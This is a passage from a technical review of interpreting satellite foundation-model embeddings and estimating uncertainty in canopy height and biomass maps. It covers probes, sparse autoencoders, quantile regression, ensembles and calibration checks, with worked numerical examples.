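Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, studied networks that take only latitude and longitude as input. They found patterns in the embeddings that correspond to rainforest in the Amazon and desert in Australia, and others that reflect image artefacts around Greenland. The networks had learned what each region is like from images or climate data during training. Finding "rainforest" in an embedding therefore does not prove that the network recognised trees in an image of that pixel.

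The simplest control is to fit the same probe to coordinates alone. If the embeddings gave an $R^2$ of 0.97 for temperature and the coordinates gave 0.93, most of that accuracy could be achieved without satellite images. Brown and colleagues included such controls in their tests of AlphaEarth. One test predicted emissivity, which measures how efficiently a surface radiates heat. The embeddings reached 0.72, while coordinates did not exceed 0.5 even with elevation added, so the embeddings clearly contain more than location in this case.

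Rahman reports no control of this kind. The test on separate blocks only partly replaces it, because neighbouring blocks often remain in the training data and have similar temperatures. A stricter test would subtract each place's average embedding and average temperature over the seven years, then probe the yearly differences. Coordinates could not account for these differences, because a place's coordinates are the same every year.

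### Splitting embeddings into features

Sparse autoencoders try to replace the dimensions with units that are easier to interpret. They rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a long learned list. An encoder calculates an activation for each feature, and a decoder uses the activations to rebuild the embedding:

$$z=S(W_{\text{enc}}e+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}z+b.$$

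The list $z$ might have 1,024 activations, and the step $S$ sets all but about 16 of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the pattern for one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat e$. Because only a few features are active for each pixel, a feature tends to specialise, for example in maize or burned forest. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature corresponds to, if anything.

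The method comes from research on language models and has only very recently been applied to satellite embeddings. The study by Betti and colleagues dates from June 2026, and the two main studies of embeddings for individual pixels date from October and November.

In the October study, *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) analysed AlphaEarth and Tessera, a similar product with 128 numbers per pixel. On one Iowa tile, 91% of the pixels where one Tessera feature was active were maize, compared with 45% of the whole tile. In fields that changed from maize to soybeans the next year, the share of pixels with an active maize feature fell from 82% to 5%, while the share with an active soybean feature rose from 5% to 83%. Location cannot explain this change because the same fields were compared in both years.

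To find features for fires and other disturbances, Young and Keshav selected those that became more active on the disturbed land than on the surrounding land after the event, but not before it. They then tested these features on other events and dated 85% of the disturbances to the expected year or pair of years, compared with typically 14 to 46% for random groups of features, depending on the type of disturbance and region. The features could not distinguish storm and bark-beetle damage from logging, because all three remove the forest canopy.

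Tessera and AlphaEarth also contain different information. After small, quickly recovering fires in the southeastern United States, the difference between burned and unburned land in Tessera was typically 1.56 times its largest value before the fire. In AlphaEarth the ratio was 1.09, so the fires barely stood out. However, AlphaEarth separated maize from soybeans more than twice as strongly as Tessera. Young and Keshav suggest that the training methods treat time differently, although comparing two products cannot prove this. These differences make it useful to test whether an embedding product shows small fires before choosing it to monitor them.

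Benson and colleagues compared features with land-cover and other maps, whose classes they combined into 20 groups such as water and cropland. A single AlphaEarth dimension typically matched 12 of the groups, while 88% of the features from one sparse autoencoder matched at most one. The 88% includes the 80% of features that matched no group, so the improvement is smaller than it first appears.

They also built a sparse autoencoder with random patterns that stayed fixed during training. Of its features, 89% matched at most one group, so the apparent specificity came from sparsity alone. A feature active on very few pixels can hardly match several broad classes. Learning the patterns did improve the reconstruction. With 16 active features, the trained version left 2.7% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, compared with 22% for the random one.

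Maps of the features can also be misleading. One woodland feature was strongest mainly in tropical rainforest climates and another in cold northern ones, but this does not show that the autoencoder had discovered types of forest. When Benson and colleagues divided forest areas into random compact regions, these matched climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did. Field data would be needed to tell whether the features separate kinds of forest or just parts of the world.

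### Does a map use what its embeddings contain?

Even if a probe can recover temperature from the forester's embeddings, the tree-height model might not use it. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the temperature information in the embeddings and measuring the effect on the model's output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of general vision models, treats the features of a sparse autoencoder as hypotheses to test in this way.

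In Tessera embeddings of California's 2021 Dixie Fire, Young and Keshav removed the 32 features they had linked to fire, and the accuracy of a linear probe for burned land fell by 19 percentage points. Removing 32 random features had no measurable effect, and removing the fire features did not noticeably harm probes for slope direction or for trees versus grass.

This is good evidence that the fire probe relies on those features. But the comparison with random features is less demanding than it looks, because only 16 of the 1,024 features are active on each pixel, so a random set of 32 contains on average half an active feature. Removing features that are equally active on burned land but unrelated to fire would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also tested a probe they had trained to find fire, so the experiment does not show whether someone else's biomass map uses the same information.

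The forester could run a similar test on the height model. A linear probe for temperature gives a direction in the embedding space, $w$, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the average embedding $\bar e$ and removing the part that lies along this direction gives

$$e'=e-\big(w^\top(e-\bar e)\big)w.$$

The original temperature probe now predicts the same temperature for every pixel. If the predicted heights change by 10 cm on average, the height model hardly uses that direction. If they change by 4 m, the height model relies on the direction, but not necessarily on temperature, because the direction may also contain information about greenness or elevation.

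The forester should train a new probe on the altered embeddings to check whether other directions still contain information about temperature. Removing an unrelated direction with similar variance instead would show how much change to expect from any disturbance of that size. The altered embeddings may also be unrealistic, because AlphaEarth's embeddings all have length 1 and the subtraction usually changes that length.

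Retraining the height model on the altered embeddings would show only whether a model can predict height without the removed information, not whether the original model used that information.

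## How does a network estimate its own uncertainty?

A forester may know which inputs or embedding dimensions led a model to estimate a height of 24 m without knowing whether the true height is likely to be within 2 m or 10 m of that estimate. To get this information, designers have to change what the network outputs, how it learns or how many times it runs on each input. The main methods differ in how much computation they need and which kind of uncertainty they can estimate.

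| Method | Added cost | Uncertainty it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood | One extra output | Aleatoric, with symmetric intervals |
| Quantile regression | One output per quantile | Aleatoric, with asymmetric intervals |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks to train | Epistemic, plus aleatoric if each network predicts a variance |
| Bayesian network | About twice as many parameters, several runs | Epistemic, plus aleatoric if the network predicts a variance |
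| Monte Carlo dropout | Many runs of one network | A rough version of the same |
| Evidential network | Three extra outputs | Both, but with a doubtful split |
| Test-time augmentation | Several runs on altered images | Sensitivity to changes in the image |

### Predicting a mean and a variance

The simplest change is to give the network a second output. For each pixel $i$, with satellite data $x_i$ and a lidar height $y_i$, the network predicts a mean $\mu(x_i)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x_i)$. Together they describe a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, of possible heights. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed heights most probable, which amounts to minimising

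$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2(x_i)}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x_i)\right].$$

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$. The network could shrink this term by predicting an enormous variance everywhere, so the second term penalises large variances. If the error is 4 m, the loss is 8.0 for a standard deviation of 1 m, 1.9 for 4 m and 2.4 for 10 m. The loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the error. Because the error at a new pixel is unknown, the network learns to predict the typical error for pixels that look alike, and it does so without training examples labelled with uncertainty.

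This variance is aleatoric and includes label noise, such as GEDI's own errors. The network also outputs a variance for kinds of forest that were missing from its training data, but that variance is unreliable because the network learned to estimate it from other kinds of forest.

### Predicting quantiles

Quantile regression does without the bell curve. The network predicts chosen quantiles, such as the height that the true value should stay below in 90% of cases. For a quantile $\tau$ and a prediction $q$, the pinball loss is

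$$\mathcal{L}_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } q\le y,\\(1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } q>y.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.9$, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction 1 m too low and 0.1 for a prediction 1 m too high. Suppose the network makes the same prediction for a group of pixels that look alike. Raising that prediction by a centimetre lowers the loss for each pixel whose true height is above it, and increases the loss by a ninth as much for each pixel whose true height is below it. These effects balance when nine times as many true heights lie below the prediction as above it, so training moves the prediction towards the 90% quantile. The 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% interval, and the 50% quantile, or median, can serve as the height estimate.

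Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026), in *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, adapted the 3D U-Net behind the European height map to predict quantiles. They retrained its height output to predict the median, added a small branch for ten other quantiles, and left most of the trained network unchanged. Predictions took less than 10% longer. On 250 test patches with about 49,000 GEDI heights, the average error stayed at 1.90 m. This figure includes low vegetation, so it is not comparable with the 4.76 m error for trees above 7 m. The 80% intervals averaged 4.8 m wide and contained 78% of the GEDI heights.

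The team also trained Gaussian versions of the network. When neither type corrected for shifted GEDI tracks, the Gaussian 80% intervals were 7.5 m wide and contained 90% of the heights. The quantile network's 90% intervals contained the same share and were 7.1 m wide, so the two methods needed almost the same width for equal coverage. The main advantage of quantile regression in this test was that its intervals contained close to the stated share of heights.

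### Why tall forests need asymmetric intervals

Satellite signals saturate in tall, dense forest. Once the leaves hide the ground, extra height changes the reflected light very little, so a stand 45 m tall can look much like one 30 m tall. Lang, Jetz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution canopy height model of the Earth*, report that estimates from standard methods level off at around 25 to 30 m. Trees above 30 m are also rare, covering only 5% of the land in their map. Most pixels that look like tall forest therefore contain forest of moderate height, and a few contain much taller forest.

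Suppose ten pixels look identical to the satellites but have true heights of 24, 26, 27, 28, 29, 30, 32, 35, 40 and 49 m. Their mean is 32 m and their standard deviation is 7.2 m, so a Gaussian 80% interval extends 9 m either side of the mean, from about 23 to 41 m. It starts below the shortest trees and ends well short of the tallest. The pinball loss is minimized by any 10% quantile between 24 and 26 m, any median between 29 and 30 m and any 90% quantile between 40 and 49 m. With the midpoints of these ranges, the interval extends 4.5 m below the median and 15 m above it. Fitting the Gaussian to the logarithm of height also makes the interval longer on the upper side, and it rules out negative heights.

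In the European network, the upper end of the 90% interval was typically 2.5 m above the median and the lower end 0.8 m below it. But asymmetric intervals cannot restore the missing signal, and for trees that GEDI measured at more than 30 m, fewer than 70% of the heights were below the predicted 95% quantile.

When Schrödter and colleagues grouped the pixels by predicted height instead, the quantiles were about right in every group. The two results are compatible, because choosing pixels for their tall trees also selects cases where the network predicted too low. A map user can expect the intervals to work on average for pixels mapped at 25 m, but not when studying the tallest stands.

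The intervals also show where the labels are poor. They were much wider at forest edges, where a 10 m error in a GEDI circle's recorded position may place it over trees instead of a field. Even so, the 80% intervals there contained only 70% of the heights. Intervals also widened on steep slopes, where GEDI tends to overestimate height. Sometimes the network was confident and GEDI was probably wrong. For example, on one piece of cropland, the predicted 90% quantile was below 10 m, while GEDI had recorded more than 30 m.

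### Buildings, trees and biomass

The choice between a bell curve and quantiles also depends on the quantity being estimated. *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks* (Yadav, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) compared the two by using a year of monthly Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images to map building height in Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and canopy height and above-ground biomass in Finland, all at 10 m resolution. The reference data came mainly from aircraft.

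The Gaussian network predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the quantile network predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which weights large errors more heavily than a plain average does, and the share of reference values inside the intervals. Perfect intervals would give 68%, 95% and 80% in the three coverage columns.

| Task | Gaussian RMSE | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 standard deviations | Quantile RMSE | Between 10% and 90% quantiles |
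|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building height | 2.56 m | 68% | 94% | 2.37 m | 82% |
| Canopy height | 2.33 m | 82% | 94% | 2.54 m | 79% |
| Biomass | 30.1 t | 75% | 96% | 32.7 t | 82% |

Yadav and colleagues give biomass in tonnes per pixel, but the correct unit is probably tonnes per hectare. A value of 30 tonnes on a 100 m² pixel would equal 3,000 tonnes per hectare, far more than any Finnish forest contains.

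Neither method was best for all three tasks, and their errors differed by less than 10%. Estimating uncertainty reduced accuracy little or not at all. Networks that predict a single value had an RMSE of 2.35 m for building height and 31.1 tonnes for biomass on the same data.

The quantile coverage looks better than it is, because Yadav and colleagues counted a value as covered if it was within 1 m of the interval, or within 10 tonnes for biomass. The coverage also does not come from the pinball loss alone, because they added a term that pushes it towards 80%. For canopy height, the Gaussian intervals contained too many errors at one standard deviation and slightly too few at two. This is typical when most errors are small and a few are very large, a pattern that a Gaussian does not fit well.

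Both networks strongly underestimated canopies above about 37 m and biomass above about 500 tonnes. The intervals widened there but still missed many true values. These pixels are rare, so they hardly affect the coverage in the table, but they matter a great deal for carbon.

### Combining several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random start, and the spread of their predictions is an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty. The copies should agree where the training data leave little doubt about the answer, and they tend to differ more where the data are consistent with several answers. A single network with fixed parameters cannot show how much its estimate depends on those parameters.

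If each of $M$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the law of total variance shows how to combine them. Imagine picking one network at random and then drawing a height from its bell curve. The expected square of a height drawn from network $m$ is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. The variance of any quantity is its expected square minus the square of its mean, so with $\bar\mu$ as the average prediction,

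$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2)-\bar\mu^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose three networks predict forest heights of 20, 24 and 28 m, with standard deviations of 3, 4 and 5 m. The average of their variances is (9 + 16 + 25)/3 = 16.7 m², and the variance of their predictions is (16 + 0 + 16)/3 = 10.7 m². The total is 27.3 m², which gives a combined standard deviation of 5.2 m. Reporting only the spread between the networks would give a standard deviation of 3.3 m and leave out more than half of the variance.

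All the networks learn any consistent error in the GEDI labels, so the spread of their predictions cannot show it. Three networks also give only a rough estimate of that spread.

### The global canopy height ensemble and its successors

The best-known ensemble in this field produced the global canopy height map by Lang and colleagues. They trained five networks with the Gaussian loss on 600 million Sentinel-2 image patches paired with GEDI heights. For each place, they ran ten images from 2020 through the ensemble, choosing one of the five networks at random for each image. Training took five times as much computation as it would for one network, but mapping took no more. The map required about 27,000 GPU hours.

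Lang and colleagues merged the ten estimates by weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so estimates with lower variance counted for more. For the three networks above, this gives 22.7 m instead of 24 m, because the network with the lowest variance predicts the lowest height. This weighting gives the smallest expected error if the variances are accurate, but the team found that it made the smallest uncertainty estimates less reliable.

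The map's RMSE was 6.0 m against GEDI heights from regions kept out of training, and fell to 5.2 m after the team discarded the 20% most uncertain pixels. Part of this improvement may come from removing tall trees, which have larger errors and larger predicted uncertainties. In a separate analysis, the team used an uncertainty threshold that rises with predicted height, which keeps tall trees in the map.

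The uncertainty also rose in some places without training labels. The study's 2022 preprint reports high values in Alaska and north-western Canada, which lie beyond GEDI's range. *Scalable deep fusion of spaceborne lidar and synthetic aperture radar* (2025), which maps the structural complexity of forests, also found higher epistemic uncertainty outside GEDI's range, as well as before 2017, when only one Sentinel-1 satellite supplied most of the data.

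Newer maps are more accurate. ECHOSAT, the yearly global map by Pauls and colleagues, had an average error of 5.85 m for vegetation above 5 m in 2020, compared with 7.97 m for the older ensemble. *CHMv2* (Brandt, Yi and colleagues, 2026) maps the world's canopy at metre resolution and reports less bias in tall forests than existing products. But ECHOSAT gives only heights, so users who need an uncertainty for every pixel cannot simply switch to it.

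Other researchers have tested the older map's uncertainties, with conflicting results. On the European test patches, its 80% intervals were 10.2 m wide and contained only 58% of the GEDI heights. Schrödter and colleagues' intervals were half as wide and contained more of the heights. In Finland, however, Yadav and colleagues found that 79% of the older map's errors were within one standard deviation, more than the expected 68%. The older map's uncertainties were much too narrow in the first test and slightly too wide in the second, perhaps because the forests and the reference data differed.

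The newer networks were also more accurate in the Finnish test. The new Gaussian network had an RMSE of 2.33 m, compared with 5.54 m for the older ensemble's map. But the new network had been trained on Finnish airborne lidar, while the ensemble had no GEDI labels from that far north.

### Bayesian networks, dropout and altered images

An ensemble tries out a handful of parameter sets. A Bayesian network aims to consider all of them, weighted by how well they fit the training data $D$. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a parameter set $\theta$, and the prediction averages over all sets:

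$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),\qquad p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes which parameters are plausible before training. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters. A common approximation stores a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter, which doubles the number of values the network has to learn, and then draws several random parameter sets for each prediction. It usually treats the parameters as independent, although a change in one can offset a change in another. Schrödter and colleagues ruled out both Bayesian networks and ensembles for their height map because they required too much computation.

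Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. All neurons are normally active during prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off at random, runs the network on the same pixel many times and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. It needs only one trained network, but the repeated runs are slow. For the global canopy map, one network took about two minutes per image tile, so 100 runs would take more than three hours per tile.

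The spread can also be far too small. In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, Young and Keshav (2026) used Tessera embeddings to estimate GEDI biomass in Guaviare, Colombia. They ran the network 100 times, switching off a different 20% of the neurons each time. Only 26% of the GEDI values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, when 68% should have. In four other regions, from Maine to Hokkaido, the share was 24 to 28%. A random forest that used the spread between its trees as the uncertainty did even worse in Guaviare, at 19%.

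The likely reason is that the spread between dropout runs or trees does not include the noise in the GEDI values. The same omission gave 3.3 m instead of 5.2 m in the three-network example. Having the dropout network predict a variance in every run would add the missing term, but the result would still need checking.

Young and Keshav prefer an attentive neural process, a network that receives nearby GEDI measurements along with the embeddings and predicts a mean and a variance. Its uncertainty can grow where the nearby measurements are few or inconsistent. In Guaviare, 79% of the values fell within one standard deviation and 94% within two, and the network was about as accurate as the dropout network. The one-standard-deviation intervals were somewhat too wide, which is usually less harmful than intervals that are much too narrow.

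Test-time augmentation runs the same network on flipped, rotated or slightly noisy copies of an image and measures how much the output varies. This shows how sensitive the prediction is to such changes, but a network can give the same wrong answer for every copy. The changes must also keep the image realistic and the true answer the same. Flipping a Finnish scene from north to south does not change the trees' heights, but it makes their shadows fall southwards, which they never do when Sentinel-2 passes in the morning. Lang and colleagues avoided this problem in their ensemble by using real images from different dates instead of altered copies.

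### Evidential networks

Evidential regression tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single run. The network predicts four numbers per pixel. The first, $\gamma$, is the height estimate. The other three, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe a distribution over possible bell curves, and give

$$u_{\text{aleatoric}}^2=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad u_{\text{epistemic}}^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

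The number $\nu$ works like a count of imaginary measurements supporting the estimate. With $\beta=32$, $\alpha=3$ and $\nu=4$, the aleatoric variance is 16 m², the epistemic variance is 4 m² and the combined standard deviation is 4.5 m. If $\nu$ were 1, both variances would be 16 m². Training maximises the likelihood of the observed heights, as with the Gaussian loss, and adds a penalty for assigning strong evidence to a wrong prediction.

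In *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite Imagery*, Bader, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this method on tree heights from inventories in Bavaria. They trained an evidential and an ordinary U-Net eight times each. The average RMSE was 5.91 m for the evidential version and 5.75 m for the ordinary one. The share of heights inside the evidential intervals differed from the stated share by 2.5 percentage points on average, so the total uncertainty was about right.

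The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is more doubtful. The inventory also records how much tree heights vary within each pixel. Averaged over image patches, this variation correlated more strongly with the epistemic estimate (0.74) than with the aleatoric one (0.53), although one would expect the reverse. Bader and colleagues suggest that mixed stands are also harder for the model to represent.

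Alternatively, the network may not have separated the two kinds of uncertainty properly. In the formulas, the epistemic variance equals the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, and the network has no labels for $\nu$ to learn from. Bader and colleagues themselves call the interpretation heuristic and advise caution. Gou and colleagues' recommendation to focus on the total uncertainty seems especially sensible for this method.

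### Uncertainty that transfers to new tasks

Most of these methods require training or adapting a network for each new task. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues, 2025) tests whether researchers can pretrain an uncertainty estimator once and reuse it, as they already do with embeddings.

The team first trained a classifier on a large set of labelled images and froze it. They then trained a small add-on network, the uncertainty module, to predict the classifier's loss from an image's embedding. Losses have different scales in different tasks, so the module learns only to rank images from easy to difficult. The trained module can score images from another dataset without labels or further training.

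The team trained one version on Sentinel-2 images of Europe and another on French aerial images with 20 cm pixels. They tested them on images of tree species in Chile and New Zealand, floating debris at sea and scenes from around the world. For each image, they found the image with the most similar embedding and checked whether the two had the same labels. Images with low uncertainty should match more often, and they did on nearly all measures.

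A module pretrained on ordinary photographs gave uncertainty scores that were worse than random, although the embeddings from its network were about as good. The module had presumably learned what makes a cat or a car hard to recognise, which helps little with a forest seen from above. Scores were most reliable when the new images had about the same resolution as the pretraining images.

Kondylatos and colleagues also trained a separate network for each new task, discarded the images with the highest uncertainty scores and measured that network's loss on the rest. The loss generally fell as they discarded more images, except on the French aerial images when they averaged the loss over all the pixels of an image. When they used the loss at each image's worst pixel instead, it fell almost as expected, so a single difficult area had probably determined an image's uncertainty score.

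Scoring small patches separately gives a rough map of the difficult areas. In the examples, the maps highlighted snow and cloud but did not always match the actual errors. The tests covered only classification and segmentation. The scores provide a ranking without units, so a forester could use them to decide which images to inspect first but would need reference heights to turn them into an interval in metres.

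## Do the estimated uncertainties match the real errors?

A single lidar height cannot show whether a predicted standard deviation of 3 m is right, because errors of 1 m and 5 m are both compatible with it. Testing an uncertainty estimate requires many pixels with reference data not used in training. Developers of satellite foundation models rarely report such tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) searched 152 papers presenting these models and found none with a measure of how well the stated probabilities match reality. Where those papers mention calibration, the term refers to calibration of the sensor. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for comparing such models, does not assess uncertainty either.

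### Checks for heights and biomass

For a measured quantity, the basic check is coverage, which must be judged alongside interval width. In the Finnish test by Yadav and colleagues, the older global canopy height map nearly matched the coverage of the more accurate Gaussian network, but only because its estimated uncertainties were much larger.

A second check divides each error by its predicted standard deviation:

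$$z_i=\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

An error of 6 m with a predicted standard deviation of 3 m gives $z=2$. If the predicted uncertainties are the right size, the $z$ values have a standard deviation of about 1. A standard deviation of 2 means that the real errors are about twice as large as predicted. The table shows both checks for the biomass models that Young and Keshav tested in Guaviare, Colombia. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, predicted quantiles here.

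| Model | R² (log scale) | Standard deviation of z | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural process | 0.75 | 1.00 | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| XGBoost | 0.74 | 1.41 | 65% | 90% | 96% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.74 | 4.14 | 26% | 53% | 73% |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 6.96 | 19% | 40% | 60% |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 68% | 95% | 99.7% |

The four models were almost equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown that two of them had uncertainties several times too small. The two checks can also give different results. The neural process had a perfect standard deviation of 1.00, but more of its errors were within one standard deviation, and more were beyond three, than a bell curve predicts.

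Tuning a model for accuracy does not necessarily fix its uncertainty estimates. Young and Keshav tried 60 settings of XGBoost, and none had both an R² above 0.71 and a standard deviation of $z$ below 1.2. For the best random forest, the standard deviation of $z$ was 1.65.

### Checks for class probabilities

A crop or land-cover classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest one is its confidence. The expected calibration error sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct:

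$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a network classifies 600 pixels with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and classifies another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A classifier can have a low calibration error without being useful. If maize covers 70% of a region, a classifier that gives every pixel a 70% probability of maize has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell which fields are maize. Lehmann and colleagues found a milder case when they compared 16 networks on four sets of satellite scenes. A baseline with untrained filters was 74% accurate and networks pretrained on satellite data averaged 85%, yet their calibration errors were nearly the same (0.039 and 0.034).

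Proper scores reward both honest probabilities and the ability to tell cases apart. A score is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected result. Two common ones, for which lower is better, are the log score and the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{Log}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log p_i(y_i),\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k\big(p_i(k)-\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]\big)^2.$$

The log score uses only the predicted probability of the true class $y_i$ and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the maize region, predicting 70% maize everywhere gives an expected Brier score of 0.42, and an overconfident 90% gives 0.50. A better classifier that could split the region into halves with 95% and 45% maize, and predicted those probabilities,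 would score 0.30.

The Gaussian loss is also a log score, and the pinball loss is a proper score for quantiles, so researchers can compare methods by computing these losses on test data. A single value is hard to interpret because the best achievable score depends on how difficult the task is.

### Right order, wrong size

The discard test removes the most uncertain pixels step by step and checks whether the error on the rest keeps falling. It tests only the ranking of the uncertainties, not their size. In an invented example that shows this, two maps have the same height estimates but different uncertainties for four kinds of forest that cover equal areas.

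| Forest | Real standard deviation of the errors | Stated on map A | Stated on map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantation | 2 m | 0.5 m | 4.6 m |
| Young mixed forest | 4 m | 1.0 m | 4.6 m |
| Old mixed forest | 6 m | 1.5 m | 4.6 m |
| Steep old forest | 8 m | 2.0 m | 4.6 m |
| Coverage within 1 stated standard deviation | | 20% | 68% |

Map A's uncertainties rank the forests perfectly by expected error, and discarding the most uncertain quarter lowers the root-mean-square error from 5.5 to 4.3 m. Its intervals are four times too narrow, but multiplying the uncertainties by four would make them right everywhere. Map B's intervals have ideal coverage overall, but its uncertainties do not rank the forests at all, and multiplying them by a single factor cannot correct this.

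### A benchmark with known uncertainty

In real data, nobody knows the true uncertainty of a single pixel. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?*, avoided this problem by simulating trees. They treated a standard forestry equation as the exact truth:

$$B=0.0673\,(\rho D^2H)^{0.976},$$

where $B$ is the tree's biomass in kilograms, $D$ its trunk diameter in centimetres, $H$ its height in metres and $\rho$ the density of its wood, which they fixed at 0.65. They drew realistic diameters and heights and added random measurement noise to the training data, in proportion to each value.

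Because the equation is known, the effect of the noise can be calculated. A tree 30 cm thick and 20 m tall has a biomass of about 629 kg. With 10% noise in both measurements, the uncertainty is about 137 kg, and with 1% noise it is about 14 kg. The benchmark's reference values are slightly harder to calculate, because a network receives only noisy measurements, and a recorded diameter of 30 cm can come from trees of many true diameters. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated 400 million noisy trees for each noise level and measured the spread of biomass among similar trees.

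They tested two small networks. One is trained with the Gaussian loss to predict a mean and a variance. The other also receives the variance of the measurement noise as an input and passes it through every layer. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated aleatoric uncertainty as a percentage.

| Noise in the training inputs | R² of biomass (Gaussian network) | Error of uncertainty (Gaussian network) | Error of uncertainty (network given the noise) |
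|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 | 999% | 931% |
| 5% | 0.997 | 134% | 142% |
| 10% | 0.989 | 23% | 20% |
| 15% | 0.967 | 63% | 48% |
| 20% | 0.956 | 96% | 88% |

The biomass estimates were good at every noise level, but the uncertainty estimates were reasonable only at 10% noise. This is discouraging for satellite maps, because the task was very easy, with two inputs and a smooth formula.

The estimated uncertainties did rise with the noise. For each test tree, Wang and colleagues correlated the estimated uncertainties at the five noise levels with the true ones, and 90% of the correlations were above about 0.95. As with map A, the estimates were well ordered but the wrong size. However, each noise level had its own network, so the result does not show that a single network can rank the pixels within a map by uncertainty.

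### Why the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate

The 999% error must be an overestimate, since an uncertainty cannot fall below zero and so cannot be underestimated by more than 100%. The test measurements contained no noise, so the Gaussian network's biomass error of 5.8% at that level came from its imperfect fit. Noise of 1% makes biomass uncertain by only about 2.2%. The variance output learns from the total error during training and cannot separate noise from poor fit, so its "aleatoric" uncertainty probably included both and mostly reflected the poor fit.

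Wang and colleagues also blame this mixing for the poor results, and add that the Gaussian loss may work badly at very low and very high noise. They expected more data to help by reducing the epistemic part. With 16 times more training data at 10% noise, the Gaussian network's biomass error fell from 14.0% to 10.4%, but the error in its uncertainty fell only from 23.3% to 20.9%. The other network's uncertainty error rose from 20.3% to 22.0% with four times more data, then fell to 19.4% with 16 times more. Changes this small and irregular could be partly due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning the size of the noise takes far more data than learning the biomass.

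A forest agency might therefore see mostly "aleatoric" uncertainty on a map and decide not to survey more field plots, even though they would have improved the map.

### Simulated buildings and expert votes

Wang and colleagues built a second benchmark from three-dimensional models of Berlin. They rendered 10,000 aerial scenes, each with many variations in sensor noise and camera angle, for networks that outline buildings. No equation gives the true uncertainty for these images, so they ran the noisy images through a network trained on clean ones and used the variation in its output as the reference. This reference is less certain because it includes that network's own faults.

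A Bayesian network and test-time augmentation both gave higher uncertainties as the noise increased. Their estimates were close to the reference for changes in camera angle (1.34 and 1.35 against 1.28 at the strongest level) but much too high for the strongest Poisson noise, which imitates low light (2.28 and 2.68 against 1.64).

In the third dataset, experts disagree about the labels. Ten experts voted on the type of neighbourhood or land cover in Sentinel images of ten European cities, choosing from 17 classes. Normal training uses the majority vote, so an image with seven votes for one class and three for another counts as certain. Training on the vote shares instead (0.7 and 0.3 in this example) lowered the average expected calibration error from 9.8 to 5.8 percentage points and hardly changed the accuracy. Collecting ten votes per image takes a lot of work, which limits the method to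 small datasets.

### Finding the wrong pixels

Later studies tested whether uncertainty estimates can locate mistakes on real maps. In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) used crop maps of France and a global dataset of forest types. They flagged pixels above an uncertainty threshold, then measured how many flagged pixels were wrong and how many wrong pixels were flagged.

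Images with high average uncertainty tended to have poor maps. The uncertainties were much less reliable for finding individual wrong pixels. An analyst could use them to choose which image tiles to inspect, but would still need to look for the errors within each tile.

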